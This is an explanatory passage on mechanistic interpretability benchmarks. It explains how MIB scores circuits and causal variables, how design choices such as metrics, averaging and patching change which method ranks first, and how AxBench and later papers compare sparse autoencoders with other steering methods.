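Both tracks use the same four tasks, and the causal variable track adds a fifth, RAVEL. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) gives the dataset sizes.

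| Task | What the model has to do | Training examples | Test examples (public / private) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification (IOI) | Complete sentences like the one about Mary, John and the apple | 10,000 | 1,000 / 1,000 |
| Arithmetic | Add or subtract two numbers of up to two digits | 34,400 (addition), 17,400 (subtraction) | 1,000 / 1,000 for each |
| Multiple-choice questions (MCQA) | Pick the letter of an answer that the question itself gives away | 110 | 50 / 50 |
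| AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC) | Pick the letter of the answer to a school science question | 2,251 (easy), 1,119 (challenge) | 1,188 / 1,188 (easy), 586 / 586 (challenge) |
| RAVEL | Name a city's country, continent or language | 100,000 | 1,000 |

Mueller and colleagues chose IOI and arithmetic because researchers had already studied them extensively, and the two multiple-choice tasks, MCQA and ARC, because researchers had not. A typical MCQA question states that a box is brown and asks what colour the box is, with four colours to choose from. The model needs no outside knowledge, so the task tests only whether it can find the right option and give its letter. ARC uses the same format but requires some knowledge of science.

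The models are GPT-2 Small, with 117 million parameters, Qwen-2.5, with half a billion, Gemma-2, with two billion, and Llama-3.1, with eight billion. MIB focuses on model-task pairs where the model gets at least 75% of answers right, since there is little point in looking for the mechanism of a skill the model lacks. The circuit track also has a small fifth model, which Mueller and colleagues trained to contain a known circuit.

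Every example comes with a fixed counterfactual input. The choice of counterfactual determines what a test measures. Swapping the roles of Mary and John tests how the model tracks who gave the apple to whom, whereas replacing both names with new ones would also test how it stores names. If each team picked its own counterfactuals, their scores would measure different things. Fixing the counterfactuals makes the scores comparable but ties every result to one choice. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that the counterfactual and the measure of the model's answer together define the task, and that no measure is perfect.

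Researchers find their circuits or concepts on the training examples, tune their methods on a validation set and check their progress on the public test set. They can't see the private test set, so they upload the finished circuit or featurizer and the leaderboard's operators score it. For IOI, the private sentences contain names and objects that don't occur in the public ones, so a circuit that works only for the public names and objects will do badly. The private set guards against memorised examples, but not against a method designed around the four tasks and the models, which are public.

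### Scoring a circuit

The circuit track treats a model as a graph. The nodes are the model's components, mainly attention heads and the feed-forward blocks between them, and an edge connects a component to a later one that receives its output. A method typically scores each edge for importance, and the highest-scoring edges form the circuit.

MIB tests a circuit by running the model on the original sentence while setting everything outside the circuit to the values it would have on the counterfactual sentence, whose answer is "John". If the circuit contains the parts of the model that matter for the task, the model should still answer "Mary".

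The strength of that answer comes from logits, the raw scores that a model gives to possible next words. MIB takes the difference between the logit of the right answer and that of the counterfactual answer, and calls it m. The faithfulness of a circuit C is

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where m(N) is the difference for the full model, m(C) is the difference when only the circuit keeps its original values, and m(∅) is the difference when nothing does. Suppose the full model puts "Mary" ahead by 4, and puts "John" ahead by 4 when every component takes its counterfactual value. Then m(N) is 4 and m(∅) is −4. If the circuit alone leaves "Mary" ahead by 2, its faithfulness is (2 + 4) / (4 + 4) = 0.75.

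A faithfulness of 0 means that the circuit recovers none of the model's preference for the right answer, and 1 means that it recovers all of that preference. The value can exceed 1 when the circuit leaves out components that normally push the model away from "Mary", because the circuit then favours "Mary" more strongly than the full model does.

Whether such a circuit is better or worse than one with a faithfulness of 1 depends on what a circuit is for. According to Mueller and colleagues, people sometimes mean the part of a model responsible for doing a task well, and sometimes the smallest part that reproduces its behaviour, failures included. MIB therefore has two scores. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size, and higher is better:

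CPR = ∫₀¹ f(C_k) dk

The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between that curve and the line f = 1, and 0 is best:

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(C_k)| dk

Here C_k is the circuit that contains a share k of the model's edges. Earlier work usually judged a single circuit, whose size depended on a cut-off the researcher chose. MIB measures faithfulness at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and estimates the two areas with the trapezoidal rule, which joins neighbouring points with straight lines.

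An invented example with only four sizes shows how the scores can disagree.

| Circuit size k | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness, method A | 0 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Faithfulness, method B | 0 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Distance from 1, method A | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Distance from 1, method B | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

Each interval contributes its width times the average of the values at its two ends. For method A,

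CPR = 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 1.0 + 0.5 × 1.1 = 0.99

CMD = 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.19

and for method B,

CPR = 0.1 × 0.45 + 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 1.0 = 0.925

CMD = 0.1 × 0.55 + 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.075

Method A scores better on CPR, and method B scores better on CMD. At half the model's size, A's circuit favours the right answer more strongly than the full model does, which raises its CPR but worsens its CMD score. Arad and colleagues suggest using CPR to find circuits that make the model perform well, and CMD to explain the whole algorithm behind a behaviour, including unwanted behaviour. Someone investigating why a model gives harmful answers would therefore choose method B.

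Both areas give most of their weight to large circuits. Circuits with at least 50% of the edges take up half of the axis, while those with less than 1%, which a person might hope to read through, take up a hundredth of it.

### Putting circuits on one scale

Circuit methods also differ in the units they select. Some choose individual edges, some choose whole components and others choose single neurons within a component. To compare their sizes, MIB converts everything into a weighted count of edges:

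|C| = Σ |N_u ∩ N_C| / |N_u|

The sum runs over the edges in the circuit. N_u is the set of neurons in u, the component where an edge starts, and N_C is the set of neurons in the circuit, so each edge is weighted by the share of u's neurons that the circuit includes. For example, if a component has 768 neurons and 100 outgoing edges, selecting one of those edges adds 1 to the sum, selecting the entire component adds 100, and selecting 192 of its neurons adds 25. Dividing the sum by the number of edges in the model gives k.

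Researchers need this kind of conversion to compare the methods, but it puts some methods at a disadvantage. A method that selects whole components has to include every edge leaving each component, even if the task uses only two or three of them. Mueller and colleagues give this as the likely reason such methods did poorly in their results.

### Which methods find the best circuits?

The most direct way to find a circuit is to patch each edge in turn and measure the effect, but that takes at least one run of the model per edge, which is impractical for larger models. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once. It uses the gradient to calculate how much the answer would change if it kept changing at its current rate as an activation moved to its counterfactual value. The estimate is poor when the response isn't linear, so a refined version based on Integrated Gradients averages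 the gradient over several steps along the way (Mueller and colleagues used five). One variant takes those steps between the two inputs, and another takes them between the activations inside the model.

Other baselines work differently. Uniform gradient sampling learns a mask that switches off as many edges as possible while preserving the model's behaviour. Information flow routes use no counterfactuals and keep an edge if the output of one component closely resembles the input of the next. Finally, a random circuit serves as a control. These are some of the CMD scores that Mueller and colleagues report, where lower is better:

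| Method | IOI, GPT-2 | IOI, Llama-3.1 | Arithmetic, Llama-3.1 | MCQA, Llama-3.1 | ARC challenge, Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random circuit | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.83 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.76 |
| Attribution patching, edges | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| With integrated gradients (inputs), edges | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
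| With integrated gradients (activations), edges | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.37 |
| With integrated gradients, whole components | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Mueller and colleagues conclude that edge attribution with integrated gradients over the inputs does best on average on both scores. Its lead on CMD is narrow, at about 0.07 averaged over all eleven pairs of model and task, compared with 0.08 for plain attribution patching, which takes less compute and does better on the two multiple-choice columns above. The main evidence for integrated gradients comes from CPR. In the scores that Arad and colleagues list, it beats plain attribution patching on all eleven pairs, sometimes by a wide margin, such as 1.63 to 0.26 for IOI in Qwen-2.5.

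Some CPR scores look strange, such as the 3.20 that integrated gradients scored for IOI in Gemma-2. Since circuit sizes run from 0 to 1, the area under the curve equals its average height, so these circuits favoured the right answer on average about three times as strongly as the full model. The same method had a CMD of 0.04 on the same task. The two scores must come from different selections of edges, because a curve with an average height of 3.20 lies at least 2.20 from the line at 1 on average. CPR rewards picking only edges that help the right answer, while CMD rewards picking edges with a strong effect in either direction.

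Patching every edge exactly did not always give the best circuits. It came first for IOI in GPT-2, with a CMD of 0.02, but scored 0.49 on the same task in Qwen-2.5, where integrated gradients scored 0.02. Mueller and colleagues explain this in two ways. The method is so slow that they had to run it on fewer examples, and it measures each edge separately, which may not predict what happens when many edges change together. For example, if two edges carry the same information, patching either one alone may have no effect, and the method would discard both. However, uniform gradient sampling considers many edges at once, and it didn't come first either.

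Whole-component circuits did worse than edge circuits on CMD in every column of the table, but not always on CPR. For MCQA in Llama-3.1, the whole-component version of integrated gradients scored 1.87 on CPR and the edge version scored 1.05. Information flow routes beat random circuits on average but did worse than them in two columns. The ranking of the methods therefore depends on the task and the metric, and some of the benchmark's other settings can change it too.

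Several of these scores leave little room for improvement. For IOI and arithmetic in Llama-3.1, the edge attribution methods scored between 0.00 and 0.01 on CMD when MIB was first published. The ARC challenge set leaves more room because the best baseline there scored 0.18.

Newer methods have already caught up with the baselines. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) tested an attribution method called RelP on the five Llama-3.1 tasks, averaging over three random seeds. RelP had the best CMD on three tasks and the second best on the other two. Entrants to a 2025 shared task also matched or beat the baselines on several model-task pairs. MIB can evaluate new methods without changing how it scores them, as long as they produce a circuit.

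### Scoring a causal variable

The second track starts from a hypothesis about the algorithm a language model follows. MIB writes the hypothesized algorithm as a causal model, a small program with named variables, and entrants try to locate one of those variables in the language model's activations.

For two-digit addition, the causal model is the carrying method taught in school, with a carry variable that is 1 when the ones digits add to 10 or more and 0 otherwise. As in the earlier example, replacing the carry in 17+25 with the carry from 30+47, which is 0, changes the causal model's output from 42 to 32.

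MIB then makes the corresponding change to the language model. An entrant submits a location (a layer and a position in the text), a featurizer, and a choice of features that supposedly hold the carry. The test has four steps:

1. Run the model on 30+47, take the activation vector at the chosen location, apply the featurizer and save the values of the chosen features.
2. Run the model on 17+25 as far as the same location and apply the featurizer there too.
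3. Overwrite the chosen features with the saved values and reverse the featurizer, which produces an ordinary activation vector again.
4. Let the model continue from that vector and read its answer.

This procedure is an interchange intervention. The submission succeeds on this pair of inputs if the model answers 32. If the model still answers 42, the features probably don't hold the carry. If it answers 77, which is the sum of 30 and 47, the features have carried over the whole answer instead of one variable. The score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of pairs on which the language model gives the same output as the causal model:

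IIA = (number of pairs where N(b, features from c) = H(b, variable from c)) / (number of pairs)

Here b is the original input, c is the counterfactual input, N is the language model and H is the causal model. Mueller and colleagues leave out any pair where N gets either input wrong without an intervention, so that N's poor arithmetic doesn't count against a featurizer.

The choice of pairs also matters here. Half of the addition pairs are random. The other half are like 17+75 and 11+71, where the tens digits being added are the same in both sums, and the results, 92 and 82, differ only because of the carry. Transferring the carry should always change the answer in these pairs. But copying the whole answer would also produce 82, so only the random pairs can reveal that a method copies too much. In about half of the random pairs, the carry is the same in both sums, so the answer should not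 change. An intervention that did nothing would therefore score about 25% overall.

For the multiple-choice tasks, the hypothesis is that a model first works out the position of the right answer and then looks up the letter at that position. For example, the original question might label its options A to D, with D correct, while the counterfactual question labels them Q, R, S and T, with R correct. Transferring the position variable should make the model answer B, the second letter in the original question, while transferring the answer variable should make it answer R. A method that mixes up the two variables will fail on one of them.

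RAVEL, which Huang and colleagues introduced in 2024, applies the same idea to facts. MIB uses the part of RAVEL about cities, with prompts such as "Paris is on the continent of". If a method has isolated the continent, then transferring that feature from Tokyo to Paris should make the model complete this prompt with "Asia", while a prompt about Paris's country should still produce "France". Isolating one attribute is difficult because the attributes are closely related. Anyone who knows that Paris is in France can infer its continent and probably its language.

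IOI needs a different measure because its causal model predicts how strongly the language model prefers one name to the other. The score is the average squared difference between the predicted and actual preference, so lower is better. The baselines cover only GPT-2 and use four attention heads that Wang and colleagues identified in an earlier study.

### Which methods find the variables?

Mueller and colleagues compared five baselines. The simplest uses no featurizer and transfers the full activation vector. Three others use desiderata-based masking (DBM), which learns from examples which features to transfer. One selects from the raw dimensions of the vector, another from the directions that PCA finds, and the third from the latents of SAEs in Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, two public collections. The fifth, DAS, learns the directions themselves instead of choosing among given ones.

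Mueller and colleagues report these results for Llama-3.1. The first number is the average percentage accuracy over all layers, and the number in brackets is the accuracy in the best layer.

| Method | MCQA, position | MCQA, answer | ARC easy, position | ARC easy, answer | Addition, carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 77 (91) | 94 (100) | 74 (84) | 88 (99) | 54 (65) |
| DBM on raw dimensions | 66 (73) | 86 (100) | 69 (82) | 85 (100) | 47 (58) |
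| DBM on PCA directions | 53 (74) | 65 (99) | 72 (83) | 84 (100) | 37 (56) |
| DBM on SAE latents | 58 (65) | 80 (99) | 55 (67) | 74 (94) | 38 (55) |
| Full vector | 46 (68) | 77 (100) | 47 (72) | 68 (100) | 35 (45) |

DAS has the highest average in every column. It also had the lowest errors on IOI, 2.20 for the position variable and 2.08 for the name variable, compared with 2.45 and 2.82 when the intervention transferred the outputs of whole heads. Mueller and colleagues note that this isn't surprising, because DAS is the only baseline whose features are learned from the causal model. Its success shows that a direction for the variable exists and that a labelled search can find it, but not that a researcher could find the variable without knowing what to look for.

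The comparison between SAE latents and raw dimensions is fairer, since DBM selects from both with the same supervision. SAE latents do worse on average in all five columns, which is a serious result because researchers built SAEs to improve on neurons. Mueller and colleagues found one exception in the whole benchmark, the continent variable of RAVEL in Gemma-2. They also found that SAE results vary a lot, sometimes approaching those of the best method and sometimes those of the worst.

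But this result doesn't show that SAEs fail in general, because MIB tests whether latents match variables that someone has already named, while researchers often use SAEs to look for concepts that nobody has thought of. Mueller and colleagues also used ready-made SAEs and didn't search exhaustively for the best settings of any baseline. A better SAE could change the result, and others can submit one to the leaderboard.

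For the answer variable, best-layer scores distinguish the methods less clearly than averages do. Even the full vector reaches 100% in its best layer, because by some layer the model has computed the answer letter, and copying the whole vector there copies the letter. The position variable is a better test, because on MCQA the full vector gets only 68% in its best layer, while DAS gets 91%. Nobody knows how high an average could go, however, because no featurizer can score well in a layer that comes before the model has computed the answer.

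The carry variable is the clearest failure. DAS averages 54% on Llama-3.1, compared with about 25% for doing nothing. Mueller and colleagues see only faint signs of success in either Llama-3.1 or Gemma-2. They suggest that the models may not have a carry variable, or may store it in a non-linear form, which DAS can't find because it searches only for linear ones. The first explanation is plausible, since Nikankin and colleagues argued in 2025 that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" rather than an algorithm.

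This ambiguity affects every low score in the track, because interchange intervention accuracy tests the method and the hypothesis together. A perfect method would still fail if the model adds numbers in a way the hypothesis doesn't describe. Scores on the carry variable are well below the maximum, for example, but it could be impossible to raise them. A low score is easier to interpret in the circuit track, because the full model reproduces its own behaviour and some large enough circuit must therefore succeed.

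### What the entry format excludes

MIB's circuit track accepts any method that can rank or select parts of a model. Its second track accepts any reversible function of an activation vector, including non-linear ones, so a method based on curved features could enter MIB without changes to the benchmark. Mueller and colleagues kept the formats broad because researchers disagree about the right units of analysis.

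Other methods don't fit either track. Someone would have to translate an activation oracle's answers into edges or features before MIB could score them. Saliency maps rank the words of a prompt rather than the parts of a model. A steering vector could perhaps enter the second track as a single direction, but steering vectors are usually meant to change a whole passage of a model's writing, and MIB checks only a short answer.

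Even for the methods it accepts, MIB scores how well they locate something, not whether anyone understands the result. A circuit containing 1% of the edges in a 30,000-edge graph still has 300 edges, and it could score perfectly on CMD even if no one could say what any of them does. Two circuits with the same score might also differ greatly in how easy they are to explain. In the second track, the benchmark's designers supply the explanation by writing the causal model. A high score confirms their explanation and shows where the language model implements it, but the method hasn't discovered it.

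MIB doesn't measure usefulness either. Mueller and colleagues write that it should help researchers decide which localisation methods are best in general, "regardless of downstream application". That aim is reasonable if precise localisation helps with most applications, such as removing an unwanted behaviour or predicting where a model will fail, but MIB doesn't test whether it does.

To audit or compress a model with circuits, an engineer needs to find a circuit for her own task, check it and then intervene on it. *CircuitKIT* (2026), which introduces a software toolkit for circuit research, classes MIB as a benchmark with fixed datasets and reports that people have had to combine several codebases themselves to connect these steps. The main obstacle is obtaining counterfactual inputs. MIB supplies them for its own tasks, but someone with a spreadsheet of customer questions has to construct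 a suitable counterfactual for each one. According to *CircuitKIT*, this difficulty has largely confined circuit discovery to a standard set of tasks.

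## How do design choices decide which method comes out ahead?

Building MIB meant choosing a metric, a way of averaging, a kind of patching and a measure of circuit size. Each choice had reasonable alternatives, and some of those alternatives would have ranked a different method first. The same problem arises in tests of steering, where researchers have argued since 2025 about whether the AxBench benchmark tested SAEs fairly.

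### Two metrics, two winners

Mueller and colleagues tested two versions of attribution patching with integrated gradients, one that scores edges and one that scores nodes. On MCQA in Llama-3.1, the node version did better on CPR, which is higher when circuits favour the right answer (1.87 against 1.05). It did worse on CMD, which measures how far circuits depart from the full model's behaviour, so lower is better (0.33 against 0.14). The ranking also reversed on the private test set, where the node version scored 1.84 against 0.95 on CPR and 0.33 against 0.14 on CMD. The metrics can disagree this much because they are computed on different circuits. Mueller and colleagues build circuits from the highest scores for CPR and from the highest absolute values for CMD.

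This reversal is an exception. Across MIB's eleven model-task pairs, the edge version has the better CMD in all of them and the better CPR in eight. The node version has the better CPR only for MCQA in Llama-3.1 and Gemma-2, and the two versions tie on CPR in the remaining pair. Anyone who looked only at CMD would conclude that scoring edges is always better.

The 2025 shared task also had different leaders on the two metrics. Arad and colleagues report that an entry by Mondorf and colleagues, which averages the scores of four methods, did best on CPR, while an entry by Nikankin and colleagues did especially well on CMD. For IOI in GPT-2, Mondorf and colleagues' entry led on CPR with 2.43 against 1.89, and Nikankin and colleagues' entry led on CMD, where lower is better, with 0.02 against 0.03. The CMD difference is too small to be a good reason for choosing a method.

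### Averages and best layers

In the causal variable track, the ranking can depend on whether one reads the average over layers or the best layer. These are the percentage accuracies for the answer variable on MCQA in Gemma-2:

| Method | Average over layers | Best layer |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 95 | 97 |
| DBM on raw dimensions | 84 | 99 |
| DBM on SAE latents | 73 | 90 |
| Full vector | 61 | 100 |
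| DBM on PCA directions | 57 | 96 |

When methods are ranked by their best layer instead of their average across layers, transferring the full vector moves from fourth place to first, and DAS drops from first to third. But as in Llama-3.1, the full vector scores 100% by copying the finished answer, which Mueller and colleagues say is "logically guaranteed" to work in the last layer. In most other layers, the vector also contains the answer's position, and copying both together fails. Those failures lower the method's average but don't affect its best-layer score.

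In each layer, Mueller and colleagues try several positions in the text and keep the best one, so when they average over layers, they are averaging each layer's best score. They also average over three kinds of counterfactual question, which change the position of the right answer, the option letters, or both.

Changing only the position of the correct answer is an easy test. Suppose D is correct in the original question and C is correct in the counterfactual, with the same four letters in both. Transferring either the position variable (third) or the answer variable (C) should make the model choose C. A method that can't separate the two variables can therefore get these pairs right, which raises its average. A leaderboard that reported the three kinds of counterfactual separately would show more clearly which methods confuse the variables.

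### Finding circuits the way the test checks them

Attribution patching needs a replacement value for every activation. The main versions in MIB take this value from the counterfactual input. Mean ablation instead uses the activation's average over the dataset, and optimal ablation uses a constant that researchers train to reduce the model's performance as little as possible.

With plain attribution patching on edges, counterfactual values gave a better CMD than averages on all eleven model-task pairs. For IOI in GPT-2, the scores were 0.03 with counterfactual values and 0.29 with averages. Mueller and colleagues expected this because MIB's test also replaces activations with counterfactual values. They add that counterfactuals isolate the difference between the two inputs more precisely, which would be a real advantage. All of MIB's published scores use counterfactual patching, so separating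 the two explanations would require scoring the same circuits again with mean ablation.

Some of MIB's other results suggest that the match matters. On CPR, averages beat counterfactual values on two of the eleven pairs, IOI in Qwen-2.5 (0.71 to 0.26) and IOI in Llama-3.1 (0.98 to 0.85). On the small model with a known circuit, MIB measures AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a random edge in the true circuit above a random edge outside it. This score involves no patching at test time, and mean ablation scored 0.78, optimal ablation 0.77 and counterfactual patching 0.73. That reverses the order on CMD, though one small model and a gap of 0.05 are weak evidence.

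### Earlier trouble with faithfulness

A year before MIB, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) showed in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* how much a circuit's score depends on such details. They took the IOI circuit that Wang and colleagues had found by hand in GPT-2 and varied the test while keeping the circuit fixed. In the original test, Wang and colleagues had replaced the nodes outside the circuit with averages, at specific positions in the sentence, and reported that the circuit kept 87% of the full model's preference for the right name.

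| Change to the test | Effect on the circuit's score |
|---|---|
| Replace edges outside the circuit instead of nodes | Much higher |
| Use values from another sentence instead of averages | Lower |
| Replace activations at every position in the sentence | Lower |
| Compute the averages from more sentences | Higher |
| Test only sentences that name the giver first | Higher than for those that name the giver second |
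| Compute a percentage for each sentence, then average | Much higher |

Some combinations gave scores above 100% or below 0%. One combination that replaced edges at specific positions, which most closely matches what Wang and colleagues had claimed about the circuit, scored well above 100%. Miller and colleagues note that such scores would have reduced confidence in the circuit and might have led its discoverers to a different one.

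The last row of the table depends only on whether we average before or after computing percentages. Suppose the full model scores the right name above the wrong one by 4 on one sentence and by 1 on another, while the circuit's margins are 3 and 2. Both sets of margins average 2.5, so the circuit scores 100% if we average first. If we compute a percentage for each sentence first, we get 75% and 200%, which average to 137.5%. These percentages can be enormous when the full model's margin is close to zero, and Miller and colleagues found outliers in the tens of thousands.

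A comparison of seven earlier studies found that no two had used the same procedure, so a faithfulness of 87% in one paper wasn't comparable to 95% in another.

Their most important result concerns models whose algorithm is known because a tool called Tracr compiled a short program directly into the transformer's weights. One such model computes the proportion of characters so far that are the letter x. One of its edges carries only each character's position, which doesn't depend on what the characters are. Replacing that edge's activation with its value on another input changes nothing, so the edge looks unnecessary, but replacing it with zeros destroys the position information and makes the edge look essential.

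Conmy and colleagues used an answer key based on removing parts of the model by setting their outputs to zero. The methods they tested instead replaced those outputs with ones from another input, which implies a different circuit, and none recovered the key completely. Miller and colleagues changed the key to match the methods, and made two of the methods work on edges, as the third already did. All three then recovered the circuit perfectly. Even when a model's program is known, then, which circuit is correct depends on what counts as removing a part.

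MIB removes most of this freedom by fixing the counterfactuals, the formula and the circuit sizes. It supplies eight kinds of counterfactual for the IOI sentences. The simpler examples above swap the roles, but the circuit track uses the kind in which a third person, such as Bob, gives the apple, so neither Mary nor John is the right answer. A different fixed procedure could still produce a different ranking.

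### The price of a node

MIB puts node methods at a disadvantage because including a node adds every edge that leaves it to the measured circuit size. Early components add the most edges because more of the model lies after them.

In a graph of 30,000 edges, the smallest circuit that MIB tests has at most 30, so a whole component with 100 outgoing edges wouldn't fit. Mueller and colleagues therefore ran their node methods on the individual neurons within components. Each neuron adds only a small fraction of its component's edges to the circuit's size, but that fraction is based on all of the component's connections, useful or not.

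Counting nodes instead of edges would favour node methods. A circuit of 300 edges that touches 60 components would have a size of 60, and a node method could include the same 60 components with all their edges at that size. Which count is fairer depends on whether the user has to work out what each component does or trace how information travels between them. The edge version won every comparison on CMD under MIB's count, but nobody has shown that it would do so under a node count.

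### Training on the variable that the test scores

DAS usually leads the causal variable track, but it is the only baseline that learns its features from the causal model. It is trained to do almost exactly what the test measures, while for an SAE the labelled examples can only help choose among existing latents.

Mueller and colleagues acknowledge this and call DAS a "skyline", an upper reference for methods that learn features without labels. On that reading, the comparison between DAS and SAEs measures how much SAEs could improve.

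Supervision doesn't guarantee the highest score. For the carry variable in Gemma-2, DAS averages 31%, while the methods that select from raw dimensions, PCA directions or SAE latents average 32% or 33%. Mueller and colleagues describe all the Gemma-2 results on this task as at chance, so the ranking there means little.

### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora et al., 2025) compares SAEs with supervised methods on two practical tasks, detecting a concept in a text and steering a model towards it. It also includes ordinary prompting and fine-tuning in the comparison. According to its title, "even simple baselines" outperform SAEs.

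The benchmark has 500 concepts for each of four layers: layers 10 and 20 of Gemma-2-2B and layers 20 and 31 of Gemma-2-9B. The concepts come from Neuronpedia, a website that publishes automatically written descriptions of SAE latents. For each concept, a language model writes 72 responses that include it, and the model under study produces another 72 without it. The supervised methods learn from these 144 examples.

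The detection test uses about 72 new examples per concept. Some are deliberately difficult because they use a related word in a different sense. A method scores each text, and AUROC measures how reliably texts with the concept rank above texts without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

For steering, the model answers ten everyday instructions while the method pushes it towards the concept. Another language model then rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept (c), following the instruction (i) and being fluent (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

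score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, while any rating of 0 makes the whole score 0. A model that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge in every sentence but ignores the question therefore gets nothing. Wu and colleagues tried 14 steering strengths, chose the best one for each concept on half of the instructions and reported the score on the other half. These are the averages over the four locations:

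| Method | How it works | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Asks a language model to rate the text, or adds a written instruction | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | Fine-tunes a small edit to the activations | – | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning | Retrains all weights (Gemma-2-2B and 20 concepts only) | – | 0.676 |
| LoRA | Fine-tunes a small addition to the weights | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | Learns one direction for both jobs from labelled examples | 0.938 | 0.543 |
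| DiffMean | Subtracts the average activation without the concept from the average with it | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE | Uses the latent with the concept's label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE-A | Uses the latent that best detects the concept in the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| LAT | Finds the main direction of difference between random pairs of activations | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| PCA | Finds the main direction of variation among texts with the concept | 0.652 | 0.105 |
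| Probe | Trains a linear classifier | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Supervised steering vector | Learns a vector that makes the example responses likelier | 0.912 | 0.026 |
| Bag of words | Counts words and ignores the model's activations | 0.914 | – |

The methods rank very differently on detecting concepts and on steering the model. A probe is among the best methods for detection and one of the worst for steering. Using labelled examples to choose an SAE latent raises the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but slightly lowers the steering score. A direction that separates texts with a concept from texts without it does not necessarily make the model write about that concept.

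The bag-of-words method does not use Gemma's activations, yet on the detection test it roughly equals the better SAE method and clearly beats the ordinary one. Wu and colleagues attribute its success to statistical biases in text written by language models. High scores for the other methods may therefore partly reflect giveaway words.

Average steering scores can also make a lead look more uniform than it is. DiffMean's average is almost 50% higher than the SAE's, but it beats the SAE on only 58.7% of concepts, counting ties as half a win. ReFT-r1 beats the SAE on 81.8%.

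AxBench takes its concepts from SAE labels, which can hurt SAEs even though it looks like an advantage. Suppose a latent is labelled "sports" but represents baseball scores. Steering with it pushes the output towards baseball scores, while the judge rates the output on sports. A supervised method doesn't have this problem, because its training examples come from the label itself. Wu and colleagues accept that the poor SAE results partly reflect bad labels, which often describe particular words and miss more abstract concepts.

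### Choosing better latents

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argued in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* that AxBench had used the wrong latents. Some latents mainly respond to patterns in the input, others mainly affect what the model writes, and few do both. For example, one latent in an early layer of Gemma-2 responds to the word "primary", but when the researchers amplified it strongly, the model wrote "school" over and over. Amplifying a latent for hair in a later layer produced a coherent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

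To find the second type, they multiply the latent's decoder direction by the model's output weights, which gives a list of 20 words that the latent should promote. They then amplify the latent while the model continues the neutral phrase "In my experience,". The output score is

S = P_after − P_before, where P = (1 − r/V) · p

Here r is the rank of the highest-ranked listed word in the model's predictions, p is that word's probability, and V is the vocabulary size. The score is high if amplifying the latent makes one of its listed words a likely continuation. It requires no labelled examples.

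They rescored SAEs on AxBench's concepts after removing latents with low output scores. The comparison below is for Gemma-2-9B and uses the scores Wu and colleagues reported for the other methods.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| SAE, output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
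| SAE, no filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| DiffMean | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE as Wu and colleagues scored it | 0.191 | 0.140 |

The filtered SAE overtakes DiffMean in both layers and ReFT-r1 in layer 31. But the filter doesn't explain all of the improvement. In layer 31, the SAE's score rises from 0.140 to 0.387 before any latents are removed, which is three quarters of the total gain. Some other change in the set-up must explain that rise, perhaps how the two teams amplify a latent.

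The filter also removes a concept from the SAE's average when its latent fails the test, while the averages for LoRA and ReFT-r1 still cover the full set. This favors the SAE by excluding concepts it handles poorly. In a separate sample of latents from all layers, a much lower threshold of 0.01 already removed about 60% of them. A fair comparison would rescore every method on the concepts that remain. The result does support the narrower conclusion that the output score can predict which latents will steer well.

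Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, questioned the labels instead. They used posts from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites where users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". They looked for latents whose activity matched a tag, required a minimum output score, and kept the 50 best matches. Then they steered layers 17 and 32 of Gemma-2-9B and rated the answers as AxBench does. On several of the sites, the SAE scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but it still scored below prompting.

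The concepts had changed here too. "Baseball" is probably easier to work into an answer than many of Neuronpedia's descriptions, and the score for prompting also rose. Jørgensen and Hansen took LoRA's score from AxBench, so its performance on the new labels is unknown. Their stronger evidence is the separate rating for including the concept. On this rating, the SAE was well behind prompting with Neuronpedia's labels, but most of the gap closed with the new labels. Easier concepts alone would not obviously close it, since they help prompting too.

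The two follow-ups disagree about what matters most. When Jørgensen and Hansen dropped the output score from their selection, performance fell only modestly, so it depended mostly on accurate labels. They also found cases where the judge scored the concept 0 although the text clearly contained it. In a small trial, Danish students rated some answers more generously than the language-model judge did, but there was no clear sign that the judge favoured one steering method over another.

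How best to select latents is still an open problem. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that choosing the latents with the highest statistical scores is not optimal across several steering methods and tasks. Other latents that point in a similar direction to a trained probe often steer about as well, possibly because the SAE has split one concept among several latents. This suggests that testing a single latent may underestimate what an SAE has learned.

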